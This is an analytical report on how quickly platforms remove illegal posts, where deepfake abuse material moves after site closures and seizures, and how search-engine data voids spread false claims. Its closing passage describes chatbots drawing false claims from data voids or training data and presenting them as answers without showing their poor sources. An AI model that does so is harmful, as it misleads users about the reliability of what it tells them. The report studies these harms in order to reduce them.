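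Slaughter and colleagues' study of Community Notes allows a similar estimate for X, because it grouped notes by how long they took to appear. Notes that appeared within 12 hours roughly halved later reposts and cut total reposts by a quarter, so about half of the reposts must still have been to come. Deleting the post when the note appeared would have prevented all of those, as long as nobody uploaded a copy.

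| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Share that deletion would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Deletion would probably have prevented a larger share of views, since views of these posts continued for longer than reposts did.

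### How long illegal posts stay up in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms send records of their removals to a public European database. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the 2024 records to measure how long illegal posts had been online. They kept only removals that the platform itself had attributed to illegality, and counted the days between publication and removal. They then fitted a survival curve to each platform's delays,

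P(t) = e^(−t/τ),

where P(t) is the share of these posts still online t days after publication and τ is the average delay. The last column below follows from the fitted curve.

| Platform | Records | Average delay τ | Still online after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 72% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 94% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 98% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% |
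| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 99% |

The true averages are probably longer, because the curve gives little weight to posts that stayed up for a very long time. The mix of content also differs across platforms. About 92 percent of the YouTube records concern copyright, so 286 days is a poor guide to how YouTube handles a fake nude. TikTok is the only one of the five with a separate figure for non-consensual intimate images, an average delay of about six days across 12,271 records.

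Platforms report reacting much faster once someone has notified them, with a median time below 24 hours. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or flags the post. If so, shortening a legal deadline from 48 hours to 24 would help much less than finding the images sooner. The database doesn't record when a platform first learned of a post, so it can't be used to confirm this inference.

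### Simulating faster removal

Leaving illegal posts online to see how far they spread would be unethical, so Truong and colleagues simulated their spread. The simulated network has 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links, taken from real Twitter data. At each step, an account may post something new or reshare something from its feed, favoring recent, popular and appealing posts. About one new post in a hundred is illegal. Each illegal post survives a step with probability e^(−1/τ), and otherwise disappears from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each value of τ and compared the results with 70 runs without removals.

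With an average delay under nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in people's feeds by 95 to 100 percent, and impressions and reach by about as much. With an average delay of one day, impressions and reach fell by only about 60 percent. When the average delay exceeded 46 days, as it does on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, removal made almost no difference to how much illegal content was circulating.

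These thresholds are less exact than they look. The simulation seems to advance one day at a time, since τ enters the survival formula in days and the accounts' activity comes from daily averages. With an average delay of one day, 63 percent of illegal posts disappear at each step, which may largely explain why exposure fell by about 60 percent. Daily steps can't represent a tweet that gets half its views in 80 minutes, so the model is better evidence about delays of weeks than about delays of hours.

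The data are also imperfect because platforms fill in the records themselves. Platforms attribute more than 99 percent of removals to their own rules rather than the law, so the sample of posts removed as illegal is small and may be unrepresentative. Truong and colleagues excluded X because its records looked suspicious.

In the simulation, illegal posts are also no more appealing than other posts. If people are more eager to share a celebrity's fake nude than an ordinary post, delayed removal does more damage than the simulation suggests. Simulated users see posts only from accounts they follow, which is a serious limitation when applying the results to any service that recommends strangers' videos.

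### Can a 24-hour deadline work on a fast platform?

Schneider and Rizoiu studied two Twitter hashtags from the second half of 2022, #climatescam and #americafirst. Half of the direct reactions to a typical #climatescam post came within 7.5 minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu estimate that a 24-hour removal deadline would still cut harmful posts by 29 percent for #climatescam and 13 percent for #americafirst. The half-life formula would give that deadline no value for a topic as fast-moving as #climatescam.

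Part of the explanation is that reactions fade quickly at first and then very slowly. In their model, the rate of direct reactions at time t after a post is proportional to (t + c)^−(1+θ), where c is 30 seconds and θ controls how fast people forget the post. The share of direct reactions that come after a removal time Δ is therefore

(c / (c + Δ))^θ.

For #climatescam, θ works out at about 0.25, so roughly 14 percent of direct reactions come after 24 hours.

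The rest of the explanation is that reactions draw further reactions. If each harmful post leads directly to n more, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n).

For #climatescam, n is 0.75, which gives a total of four posts. Deleting every harmful post 24 hours after it appears lowers n by 14 percent, to about 0.65, and the total to about 2.8, a 29 percent reduction. Deadlines reduce the total more for content that spreads more readily. If n were 0.9, the same deadline would cut the total by 55 percent, which is another reason to review viral posts first.

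At first sight Truong and colleagues are the more optimistic about a delay of one day, with a cut of about 60 percent. But their one day is an average. Some posts disappear within minutes and others last a week, and the early removals do most of the good. Suppose removal times follow their survival curve and views have half-life H. The average share of views prevented is then

1 / (1 + τ ln 2 / H).

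With a six-hour half-life, removing posts after an average delay of 24 hours would prevent 27 percent, while removing every post at exactly 24 hours would prevent 6 percent. A removal in their simulation also clears the post from every feed at once, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu apply a separate 24-hour delay to each new harmful post.

At long delays the disagreement reverses. The #climatescam formula, extended to 46 days, still gives a cut of about 14 percent, while Truong and colleagues find almost none. Measurements from Facebook and X are closer to Truong and colleagues' result. Facebook's deletions after 30 hours prevented under 1 percent of engagement, and notes on X that took more than 47 hours arrived with about 2 percent of reposts still to come.

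Estimates of the benefit of removing content after about a day mostly fall between 10 and 30 percent for Twitter and Facebook. That benefit is worthwhile, but Schneider and Rizoiu's estimates assume that the platform finds every harmful post and that the delay is measured from publication.

### Combining removal with milder measures

A platform can also slow a post down before deciding whether to delete it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) modelled 454 bursts of false or misleading stories on Twitter during the 2020 US election, totalling about 10.5 million posts. In the model, a story gains momentum when people with many followers post about it, and loses momentum over time.

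Deleting everything about a story after 30 minutes cut the number of posts by 93.8 percent, while deleting it after four hours cut the number by 55.6 percent. Platforms are unlikely to do this for every false story, and deleting all posts that match a search term would also delete corrections.

Milder measures were surprisingly effective. Reducing every story's momentum by 10 percent after four hours, for example by no longer recommending it, cut posts by 45.3 percent. Prompts that made people 10 percent less likely to share cut posts by 26.4 percent. Small changes have large effects in this model because they compound as a story spreads.

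Bak-Coleman and colleagues then tested a modest package:

- The platform slows 5 percent of stories by 10 percent after two hours.
- It deletes a fifth of those stories after four hours.
- Prompts reduce sharing by 10 percent.
- Accounts that Twitter had already banned stay banned, and verified or very large accounts are banned after spreading three false stories.

Together, these measures cut posts by 53.3 percent in the model, almost as much as deleting every story after four hours, although the platform deletes only 1 percent of stories. A stronger package cut posts by 63 percent. Nobody has tested either package on a real platform, and the model covers only the bursts, so it leaves out much of the later discussion.

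Accuracy prompts would do little against a sexual fake, but slowing its spread could still help. In the six-hour example, suppose the platform stops recommending a reported image while a moderator reviews it, and this doubles the half-life to 12 hours without changing the eventual total of views. Removal after 17 hours then prevents 37 percent of views instead of 14. Truong and colleagues also suggest reducing a post's visibility during review. Wrongly slowing a lawful post does less damage than wrongly deleting it, so platforms can slow a post on weaker evidence than they would need to delete it, which is useful when moderators have a backlog.

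### What late removal still does for a victim

Even when removal prevents only a small percentage of a post's views, that can be a lot of people. The Swift post had received 45 million views when it was deleted after 17 hours. If its half-life was six hours, deleting it prevented about 7 million more.

For a woman who isn't famous, most of the views may come late. Suppose only a few people share a fake of her, but it turns up whenever somebody searches for her name, and it would get two views a day for five years. Removing it after a month would prevent 98 percent of those views, including some by employers or a new partner.

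View counts don't reflect all of victims' reasons for wanting an image removed. For *‘It’s torture for the soul’*, McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 75 people who had experienced image-based sexual abuse, and they list "constancy" among five kinds of harm. *From digital harm to recovery*, which sets out a Dutch approach to helping victims, describes swift removal as the immediate priority for many victims and their families. In an expert opinion on the Digital Services Act, McGlynn and Woods (2022) argue that swift removal may significantly reduce the harm and harassment victims experience.

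But removal doesn't always bring relief. *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, a review of research on technology-assisted child sexual abuse, reports that the fear of somebody uploading the material again persists after it is removed. "You can delete it, but it's never fully deleted," one victim said. Some people interviewed for *Behind the Illusion*, a study of coercion in pornography, had searched for their images and tried to get them taken down, but the images resurfaced.

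## Where abusive material goes after a removal

When a platform deletes an image or an abuse site closes, posting and viewing can move to other sites, which is called displacement. The removal still reduces total viewing if only some of it moves. For example, if a site with a million views a month closes and 40 percent of the viewing moves to other sites, the closure prevents 600,000 views a month.

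After a forum is removed, posting may recover elsewhere more fully than viewing does. Committed users will look for a new forum, but people who found the old one through a search may not. Researchers can count a forum's posts from outside but usually can't see its traffic, so most of the evidence is about posting.

### Telling displacement from growth

Suppose the number of AI fakes posted on a forum rises from 1,000 to 1,300 a week after a rival site closes. If posts of other sexual material on the forum rose by 20 percent over the same months, the forum was probably growing anyway, and that growth alone would have brought the fakes to about 1,200 a week. The other 100 may have come from the rival's users or from people trying out a new image generator.

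If the closed rival site used to get only 30 posts a week, its users can't account for 100 extra posts a week unless they now post much more than before.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In February 2018, Reddit banned a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). MrDeepfakes opened within about a week of the ban and became one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes.

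On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, making it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently cut them off.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other forums. They call two of these Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. The third is 4chan, an anonymous message board, where they counted posts in a section for sexual requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86.1 percent asked for a fake of a real person. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

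The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much people would have posted without the vote and the closure. For each forum, they looked for a weighted average of its other sexual boards or categories that closely tracked the fakes board before the vote. If Y_t is the number of posts on the fakes board in week t, and X_jt is the number on comparison board j, then

gap_t = Y_t − Σ w_j X_jt,

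where the weights w_j are never negative and add up to 1. The weights stay the same after the vote, so a positive gap means that people posted more fakes than the comparison boards would predict. The data cover 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 after the vote.

To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison board, as if the vote had affected that board instead. They then ranked all 27 boards by how much worse the weighted average fitted after the vote than before it. The original board ranked first, which had a 1 in 27 chance of happening by luck (p = 0.037).

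| Forum | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | Posts of fakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B | Newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
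| Website B | Posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan | Posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap in posts is roughly half of the board's average weekly posting on Website A and about a third on 4chan. For "AI-generated" posts on Website B, it is only about a tenth.

### Did MrDeepfakes' users move?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that legal pressure mainly moved activity between platforms, though they also describe clear overall growth. Their numbers fit growth better than a simple move. They cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts and 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 posts a week over the site's seven years. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that weekly average.

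Over the 23 weeks, Website A also gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than predicted, which is more than the total in the MrDeepfakes count. Some people may be counted twice, because the study counts anyone who posts after two months without posting as newly active. MrDeepfakes may also have been much busier near the end, and people who only watched videos there may have begun posting elsewhere. Still, the known MrDeepfakes posters could not have produced the whole increase without posting far more than they used to.

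The comparison boards control for general growth in sexual posting, but not for growth specific to AI fakes. Better or cheaper image tools would have widened the gaps even if Congress had done nothing. Website B had also only recently introduced its "AI-generated" tag, so some users may have switched to it from "Celebrities" or "Fakes" without posting any more.

On Website A, the gap began to open in mid-March and was obvious by mid-April, before the House vote. Users may have been anticipating the American law, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks from illegal content by 16 March. They are unlikely to have anticipated MrDeepfakes' sudden loss of a supplier. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, the average gap was 763 posts a week. The increase therefore seems real, but the earlier starting date doesn't help explain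 its cause.

4chan's results have a different problem because the site was down from 14 to 25 April and came back only three days before the vote. The researchers were therefore comparing boards that were all recovering from an outage. With only nine suitable comparison boards, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10.

The study can't separate the effects of the vote and the closure, because the two events were only a week apart. It also can't show whether the Act's 48-hour removal duty works, since the data end more than seven months before the duty took effect. The researchers found no sign that any of the three forums was removing fakes during the study.

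The researchers also did not measure viewing. They argue that the rise in posting probably understates the rise in engagement, but viewing may have fallen. MrDeepfakes had been the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, so its closure removed the site that casual searchers were most likely to open. Website A, by contrast, shows its fakes board only to registered users.

Victims may, however, have less chance of getting material removed from sites with smaller audiences. Website A appears to ignore takedown requests and has no formal process for making them. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request, but other users may already have saved the images.

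The study gives good reason to doubt that the vote and the closure reduced posting on these forums, but it is much weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

### What followed the 2026 seizures

In June 2026, the Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations made the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act. The two domains had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France. French authorities then arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

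On 14 September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 more domains. The sites had sold deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). One woman's complaint had started the investigation. Prosecutors had charged nobody at the time, and Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026).

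A domain seizure takes away a site's address. Visitors to the domains seized in June now see a law-enforcement notice, according to TechSpot. But a seizure doesn't necessarily delete the files, and an operator who still has them can publish them at another address. Bragg's office promised to watch for this. In the June case, the arrest and the loss of money may make a return harder than losing a domain alone would.

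There is very little evidence about where the material went after the seizures. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) found 47 records from one seized domain in Google's results more than a month later, and reports that the people producing deepfakes have "moved into the shadows" after several closures. A move to less visible places could reduce casual viewing while making the images harder for victims to find and report. Nobody seems to have published counts of posts or visits on other sites before and after either set of seizures. Such counts would help to separate displacement from growth, because a sudden jump after both the June and September seizures would be hard to explain by gradual improvements in image tools.

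An older case suggests that viewers can move too. In 2018, two large sites for advertising sex work stopped operating within two weeks of Congress passing two anti-trafficking bills. Research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that advertisements and visitors on offshore sites rose significantly within months. Those advertisers wanted paying customers, so they had a stronger reason to move than people who share fakes for free.

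### Companies that serve abuse sites

Police and prosecutors usually have to pursue sites one at a time. A company that supplies many of them could disrupt them all at once. Morgan, Farid and Nightingale looked for such companies in *The Backbone of Abuse*, which the Journal of Online Trust and Safety published in September 2026. In February and March they checked 400 web addresses and found 88 sites hosting AI-made NCII, including 38 dedicated to it. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives these counts for the 38 dedicated sites:

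| Service | Company | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 identifications |
| Directing a typed address to the site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 identifications |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 identifications |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 identifications |

(Some totals differ from 38 because the researchers counted services they could identify, and a site may use several or none.)

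The hosting figure is uncertain because Cloudflare often sits between visitors and the server that stores a site's files, so an outside check may detect Cloudflare without finding the real host. The counts also don't measure whether a site would close if it lost a supplier. An operator can easily get a new security certificate, for example, but may struggle to find another host willing to take the site.

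Google told the news site 404 Media that it couldn't investigate without the sites' addresses, while Cloudflare and Proton did not comment. Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists no voluntary domain terminations, but it separately lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material, so the company can evidently cut off many customers when it decides it must.

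MrDeepfakes is the best example of how losing a supplier can shut down a site. Its operators blamed the closure on one provider. About a year and a half later, *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) still described the site as defunct. Even if its users went elsewhere, they lost a large archive and a well-known meeting place.

### Action against image tools

Other efforts target the tools people use to make the images. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Take It Down Act does not cover toolmakers or people who teach others to use the tools.

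Nudify sites rely on many of the same suppliers as abuse sites. Indicator reviewed 85 nudify sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 let customers sign in through Google.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024. By June 2025, one company had agreed to stop running them and pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Chiu said ten sites were "offline, or they are no longer accessible in California", according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. If a site is blocked only in California, customers elsewhere can still use it to make fakes of Californians.

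The wider market survived, with ten leading nudify sites receiving more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. Closing a tool may help its competitors. ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, found advertisements using the names of defunct tools to attract people searching for those tools.

Medeiros and colleagues looked for similar shifts in 282,154 comments from a 4chan community and 78,308 Reddit submissions from June to November 2025. In May, Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, had removed models designed to imitate real people. On 4chan, mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers call possible displacement. Their data begin on 9 June, so they can't compare the peak with normal activity before the ban.

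A change by one nudify app had a clearer effect. The app had given users credits for recruiting customers, but in October it reserved the right to end rewards and cancel credits. Reddit mentions of the app then fell sharply, although some users moved to alternatives. Two-thirds of the users who mentioned any nudify app had also posted a referral link, so ending rewards may reduce promotion more than deleting the links one by one.

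Cutting off payments works on the same principle, but operators can adapt. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite services that turned to cryptocurrency after card processors withdrew. Payment companies also can't stop people who make and share fakes for free, as many on 4chan do.

Restricting easy-to-use tools could still deter people who lack technical skills. Using an automated count, Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images on 4chan got a reply with an image or a tool. Someone who can't make a fake or get a stranger to make one may give up if the nudify sites are gone, but others will learn how. Of 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught or shared tools, though this may be because more determined users were more likely to seek help.

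Ding and colleagues divide the technology behind these images into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors, and argue that replacements keep appearing when action targets one category at a time. Acting on several at once should make replacement harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

### When banning communities reduced harmful posting

Research on other harmful communities suggests that some bans reduce activity and toxicity on the platform that imposes them. As evidence, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study by Chandrasekharan and co-authors of hate speech after Reddit's 2015 community bans, and one by Jhaver and co-authors of bans on Twitter. Other studies they cite found that banned communities moved elsewhere and stayed active, often in less visible places.

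These findings are compatible because Reddit can become less hateful even if some of the people it bans carry on elsewhere, where a study of Reddit alone would miss them. Banning a community probably helps most on a large general platform, where many people see its posts without looking for them. Visitors to a dedicated abuse site went there on purpose, so more of them will probably seek a replacement when it closes.

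Moving from a large platform to a small forum also reduces the harm of false news more than that of sexual images. A false story has few people left to deceive on a forum whose members already believe it. A fake nude reaches fewer people there, but it still harms the woman shown, and she may be unable to get it removed.

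## Data voids in search engines and chatbots

People who never visit a fringe forum can still come across its claims through a search engine. Search engines can only rank what other people have published, so if no reliable publisher has written anything that matches a query, other matching pages rise to the top. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd, who studies technology and society, called a search term like this a data void in *Data Voids* (2018).

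In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time never told users there wasn't enough information. Their designers wanted them to return "something, anything". Most data voids do no harm because hardly anyone searches for the terms. They become a problem when many people suddenly do, perhaps because of a news event or because a reporter has used an unfamiliar phrase.

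Golebiewski and boyd describe five types of void:

| Type | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Searches surge before reporters have published much | "Sutherland Springs", a Texas town where a mass shooting took place |
| Strategic new term | Manipulators adopt a phrase, fill its search results and push it into the news | "crisis actor", a label for shooting victims who are supposedly performers |
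| Outdated term | Publishers stop using a term that people still search for | "social justice warrior" |
| Fragmented concept | Different wordings for one subject lead to different sets of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" |
| Problematic query | Few good pages answer a disturbing question directly | "did the Holocaust happen?" |

Search engines can handle outdated terms and problematic queries much more easily than breaking news or strategic terms, according to the report extract in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019).

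### A breaking-news void, hour by hour

Google doesn't publish the results people saw on a given day, so a timeline of the Sutherland Springs void on 5 November 2017 has to be approximate.

- **About 11:20 a.m.** A gunman attacked a church in the town, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Sutherland Springs church shooting*. Until then, few people outside the area had any reason to search for its name.
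- **From about 11:40 a.m.** Newsrooms with a breaking-news team can sometimes publish within 20 minutes, reporters told EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *The spike and the long tail*. Such early stories are short, and they don't name an attacker until the authorities have confirmed who it was.
- **The next few hours.** As searches surged, people who were coordinating on forums posted about the shooting on Twitter and Reddit, because search engines lift posts from those sites when there is little else to show. They hinted that the gunman belonged to antifa, a loose label for anti-fascist groups, and used fake accounts to put the idea to journalists. False stories about a planned antifa uprising were already popular, according to Snopes.
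- **As reporters noticed the rumour.** Newsweek covered it under a headline that repeated the accusation and attributed it to far-right media only at the end. Google's results cut off the attribution.
- **Hours or days later.** The Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the rumour after searches had died down. The San Antonio Express and a few blogs had done so much sooner.

Reliable news of the shooting probably reached searchers quickly. The data void was about the gunman's identity and motive, because people could make up claims about both before reporters could confirm anything.

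EC and colleagues think that slower voids may do more damage. Conspiracy theorists began calling victims "crisis actors" after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, but the phrase only became widely known in 2018. For six years, the few people who searched for it found mostly conspiracy material. Golebiewski and boyd, by contrast, consider voids mostly harmless until searches rise. If a breaking-news term got a million searches in a day and a tenth of them led to a false page, there would be 100,000 misleading searches. An obscure term with 500 searches a day, 80 percent of them leading to a false page, would produce 876,000 over six years. Search companies don't release the data needed to settle the question.

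### Does searching help people spot false news?

Teachers and campaigners often advise people to look up a suspicious story. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested that advice in five experiments with Americans. Participants read popular recent articles and rated each one as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to provide the right answers.

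In studies 1 and 5, some participants searched online before rating an article, while a control group did not. In the other three studies, the same people rated an article, searched and then rated it again. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the chance that a participant rated an article true.

| Study | When people rated the articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
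| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | After three to six months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 (COVID-19 stories) | Within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Within 72 hours | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every study. In study 2, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false. Some people might have changed their answers just because they were asked twice, but the two studies with separate control groups don't have this weakness.

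Those two studies also found that searching raised belief in true articles by at least as much. People seem to believe whatever they look up more readily, presumably because they find other pages that agree with it.

Study 5 recorded the search results through a browser extension. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the news links came from unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only highly reliable sites. This fits the idea of data voids, though it doesn't prove that the unreliable results caused the belief. Participants chose their own search terms, and those whose terms returned unreliable sites may have been easier to persuade.

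The wording of a search greatly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches about the article, 63 percent of those that included both words returned an unreliable site, but none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. More generally, 77 percent of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches.

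Advice against pasting headlines into Google would therefore help only a little. About 9 percent of searches used the headline or web address, and roughly 26 percent of all searches returned an unreliable site. If the people who used the headline or address had searched like everyone else, that figure would have been 21 percent.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. After searching the internet, its 104 participants gave misleading videos a lower average credibility score, 1.9 instead of 2.2. They already had little faith in the videos, and good material about the claims may have been easy to find. Aslett and colleagues have much more data, but their experiments don't show that searching always makes people more likely to believe misinformation.

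### Google's warning banners

A search engine can warn users that it has found no good results. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, measured how often Google did so. They took 1.4 million queries from search links shared on social media and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

About 1 percent of the queries produced a banner, but nearly all of these banners said that the results matched the query poorly. A separate banner, which warned that the results might be unreliable, appeared for 301 queries (0.021 percent) in the first round and for 0.015 percent of queries in the second. It did not appear in the third round, although the average quality of the websites in the results had barely changed. Google appears to have dropped the banner around August 2024, shortly before the US presidential election.

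The banner appeared inconsistently while it existed. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries roughly every four hours, and on average 3.2 percent of the queries that showed a banner no longer showed it at the next search.

The researchers also trained a program to recognise results pages like those with the banner. It found roughly 58 times as many such pages as Google had labelled in the first round, and roughly 29 times as many in the second. Under a simpler measure based on the average reliability score of the websites listed, only 17.9 percent of the pages Google labelled in the first round counted as low quality. Google and the researchers evidently disagreed about which results deserved a warning.

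Robertson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that warnings generally help people judge poor search results. But a warning against trusting the results doesn't answer the searcher's question, and it doesn't help a woman whose fake nude is among them.

### Filling a void with reliable pages

Publishing reliable pages under a neglected search term is a form of counter-flooding that dilutes the bad results and also answers the searcher's question. It may need far fewer items than a flood of concert photos, because search engines rank pages by their reputation as well as their wording.

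A 2004 contest showed how much a blogger's standing can matter in search rankings. The organisers announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and challenged search consultants to get a page to the top of Google's results for it. The blogger Anil Dash won by writing a single post and asking readers to link to it. Nieman Lab reported that his post was still the top result fifteen years later.

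Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, modelled the competition to fill a void as a game. A "disinformer" and a "mitigator" each have a fixed pool of pages and publish one per turn. The search engine ranks pages by

score = ½ (relevance + influence),

where relevance measures how well the text matches the search terms and influence depends on links from other pages. Each side's prominence is the sum of 1/rank over its pages. If the mitigator's pages are first and fourth, its prominence is 1 + ¼ = 1.25. A disinformer in second and third place has ½ + ⅓ = 0.83 and is losing.

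Publishing a page costs e^influence, so influential pages cost more. The researchers compared three strategies for the mitigator:

- **Random:** publish pages in any order.
- **Greedy:** publish the most influential pages first.
- **Multiobjective:** weigh each page's score against its cost.

The game used Wikipedia articles about opposing ideas, such as optimism and pessimism, with one side arbitrarily labelled disinformation. During the first half of the game, Greedy did better than the other strategies 95 percent of the time, while Random did best only 3 percent of the time. An early lead is valuable if most people search early, but the disinformer eventually won three of the four contests. A parallel set of games, about facts in a database, also suggested that having good material matters more than ordering it cleverly.

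Multiobjective cost less than Greedy at first but was less effective. With the published weights, it always ranks the less influential of two equally relevant pages first. In practice, this would mean publishing a specialist fact-check before approaching a national newspaper. The saving is temporary because a mitigator that eventually publishes its whole pool of pages incurs the same total cost in any order.

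The cost estimates are also doubtful. Influence runs from 0 to 1, so the most influential page possible costs only 2.7 times as much as the least influential. Getting a national newspaper to cover a rumour is surely far more than 2.7 times as hard as writing a blog post. The model also lets the mitigator publish from the first turn, whereas the reporters covering Sutherland Springs had to establish the facts first.

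The researchers then studied real search results for Nellie Ohr, a little-known woman whose husband worked at the US Justice Department. In mid-2017, when almost nothing reliable about her was online, conspiracy theorists began promoting her name to discredit the investigation into Donald Trump and Russia. The researchers used Google's date filter to reconstruct the results month by month. Hostile pages filled the results first, rebuttals rose in the rankings later, and the balance between the two stabilized after about two years.

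When the researchers replayed the contest with the most influential rebuttals first, the mitigator led for more of the early turns. The rebuttals' actual order did about as well as a random one, probably because nobody was coordinating them. The reconstruction is imperfect because the date filter misses some pages, but the advice for people who want to fill a void is sensible. They should first persuade a well-known site to publish an accurate page, then link to it from their own sites.

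*Datavoidant* (2022) describes a tool to help independent journalists find and fill political data voids. Search companies can also point out gaps, but people have to write pages to fill them.

News coverage can also prompt people to search for a term. In February 2018, CNN interviewed David Hogg, a survivor of a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that he could deny being a crisis actor. Searches for "crisis actor" peaked the next morning. By then, searchers would almost certainly have found accurate articles, but many had probably never heard of the theory before. When a term is obscure, it may be wiser to publish a page that searchers can find but not advertise it.

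### When the search term is a person's name

Filling a data void is a suitable response to disinformation because an accurate page can undo the harm. In August 2019, the top YouTube result for Robbie Parker, whose child was murdered at Sandy Hook, was a video claiming he was a crisis actor. An accurate page ranked above it would make people less likely to watch the video, and might persuade those who had already seen it that it was false.

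Filling a data void with other pages can only make a sexual image harder to find. Suppose 1,000 people a year search for a woman's name, half of them open the top result and 2 percent look at the second page. If her new profile, employer's page and published work push a fake nude from the top result to the second page, the number who see it falls from 500 to 20 at most. That reduction would matter a great deal when she applies for a job. Filling is easiest for somebody with an unusual name and few existing results, but a single abusive page can reach the top under the same conditions.

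Someone who has heard about a fake nude of a woman will search for her name with "nude" or "deepfake." Her professional pages don't match that search, and she may not want to publish a page that mentions the fake. Filling the void also requires her to put more about herself online, which could be dangerous if a former partner is stalking her. Filling is a reasonable supplement to removal, especially while she waits, but a poor replacement.

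### Chatbots and the Pravda network

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its language model's training data or from a web search it runs before answering. If the search leads to a data void, the chatbot may present what it finds there as an answer, and the user may never see how poor the sources were.

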